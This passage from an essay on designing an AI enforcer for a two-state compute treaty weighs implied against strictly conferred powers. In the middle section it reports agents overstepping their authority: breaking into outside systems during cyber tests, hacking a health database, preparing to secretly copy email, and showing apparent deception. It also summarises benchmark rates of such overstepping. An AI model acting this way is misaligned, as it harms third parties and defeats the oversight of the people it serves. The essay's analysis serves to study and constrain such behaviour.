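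"Incidental" is a looser standard than "essential". It suits a user who can dismiss an agent that goes too far, but neither A nor B could dismiss a shared enforcer alone. The enforcer also has two principals whose interests conflict. If B wants A's data centre inspected and A doesn't, the enforcer can't interpret the silence in a way that is loyal to both. Kolt's rule against exploiting gaps would then stop it from using the silence to help B against A. It could ask both governments for clarification, but A would refuse to grant the power.

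### Agents that exceed their authority

These rules assume that an agent will stay within its authority once it has worked out what that authority is. Several 2026 reports describe agents that did not. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called this an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents (Abdullahi 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). The institute's cyber tests were permissive and involved real outside systems. The agents also appeared to deceive, according to the headline of Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs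 of deception during safety tests*.

ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian national health database while doing research. The hack became public in September. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that another agent had prepared to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never did so.

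*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents overstep, which incident counts don't show. Its 286 tasks were built from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Four models attempted each task in three kinds of supporting software and at two levels of reasoning effort. The agents acted outside their authority in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs, and the rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1 per cent at high effort and 19.3 at low), so designers can't rely on longer reasoning to keep an enforcer within its authority.

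Agents overstepped in 14.0 per cent of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6 per cent of the others. This supports Kolt's advice to ask, although the tasks in which agents chose to ask may have been easier to get right. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures in the task (23.5 per cent) than when an outsider planted malicious instructions (17.6 per cent). Protecting an enforcer from manipulation by A and B would therefore leave much of the overstepping unaddressed.

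Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with an authorised route that was meant to be sufficient and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. The models that completed at least nine tasks in ten exceeded their authorisation in 43 to 61 per cent of runs, while those that did so least also finished far fewer tasks. The most common fault was collecting more data than the task allowed, usually early on, which for a treaty enforcer would mean reading records it had no right to see.

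Both experiments were designed to tempt the agents, so neither rate applies to ordinary use, and Cao and colleagues describe theirs as a stress test. People who audited 20 of its tasks judged the authorised route feasible in only 70 per cent. Some overstepping may therefore have been hard to avoid, although at least one model completed 86 per cent of the analysed tasks without overstepping.

Neither experiment involved a treaty, but the shortcuts were useful without being essential, so they raise the question the judges faced in 1949. An agent that takes such shortcuts is likely to find implied powers too easily. Even a low rate of overstepping would matter, because an enforcer makes so many decisions. If it made 100,000 a year and overstepped in one out of a thousand, it would exceed its powers against states a hundred times a year.

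### A strict rule and its cost

Under a strict rule of conferred powers, the enforcer may do only what the treaty expressly authorises. A party can then tell from the text the most that the enforcer may do to it. Programmers can also back the rule with fixed permissions outside the model, which give the agent less opportunity to exceed its powers.

The rule is also easier for drafters to work with than a default that bars states from doing anything the treaty doesn't permit. Nobody can list every useful thing A might do with a computer, but the powers an enforcer might need are fewer and more familiar, and older treaties offer models for most of them. B can foresee whether it will want inspections and ask for them before signing.

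The drawback is that a state can disable enforcement by keeping a necessary power out of the text. A might accept a low cap on computation, propose leaving inspection to an annex, and then never agree to the annex. Or it might accept inspections of "declared" data centres and keep one undeclared. B would then have a valid prohibition but no way to check A's compliance, much like the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention. In the peace treaties case of 1950, the judges would not repair a disabled arbitration clause, which suggests that a court would not fill the gap for B.

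B can't foresee every power it will need either. Suppose the two states later agree to ban merging models. Merging takes so little computation that it may hardly show in the computing records, so the enforcer would have to examine the models themselves. The states had no reason to include that power when they drafted the enforcer's powers.

Allowing implied powers would solve this, but the enforcer would then decide how far its own authority extends. A narrower exception would let it imply only the powers to ask questions, request access and report a refusal, which are of the kind the UN gained in 1949. A would lose little if the enforcer implied such a power wrongly, and if A refused a request, B would at least find out.

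The treaty could also require the enforcer to report when it can't verify compliance and to name the power it lacks. If A then refused to grant that power, B could suspend its own side of the cap. A would no longer gain much by leaving the power out of the treaty, and the software would not have enlarged its own mandate. B might use a trivial difficulty as an excuse to escape the cap, so an outside arbitrator should first confirm that the missing power is essential. A person would then apply the 1949 test before anyone used the power.
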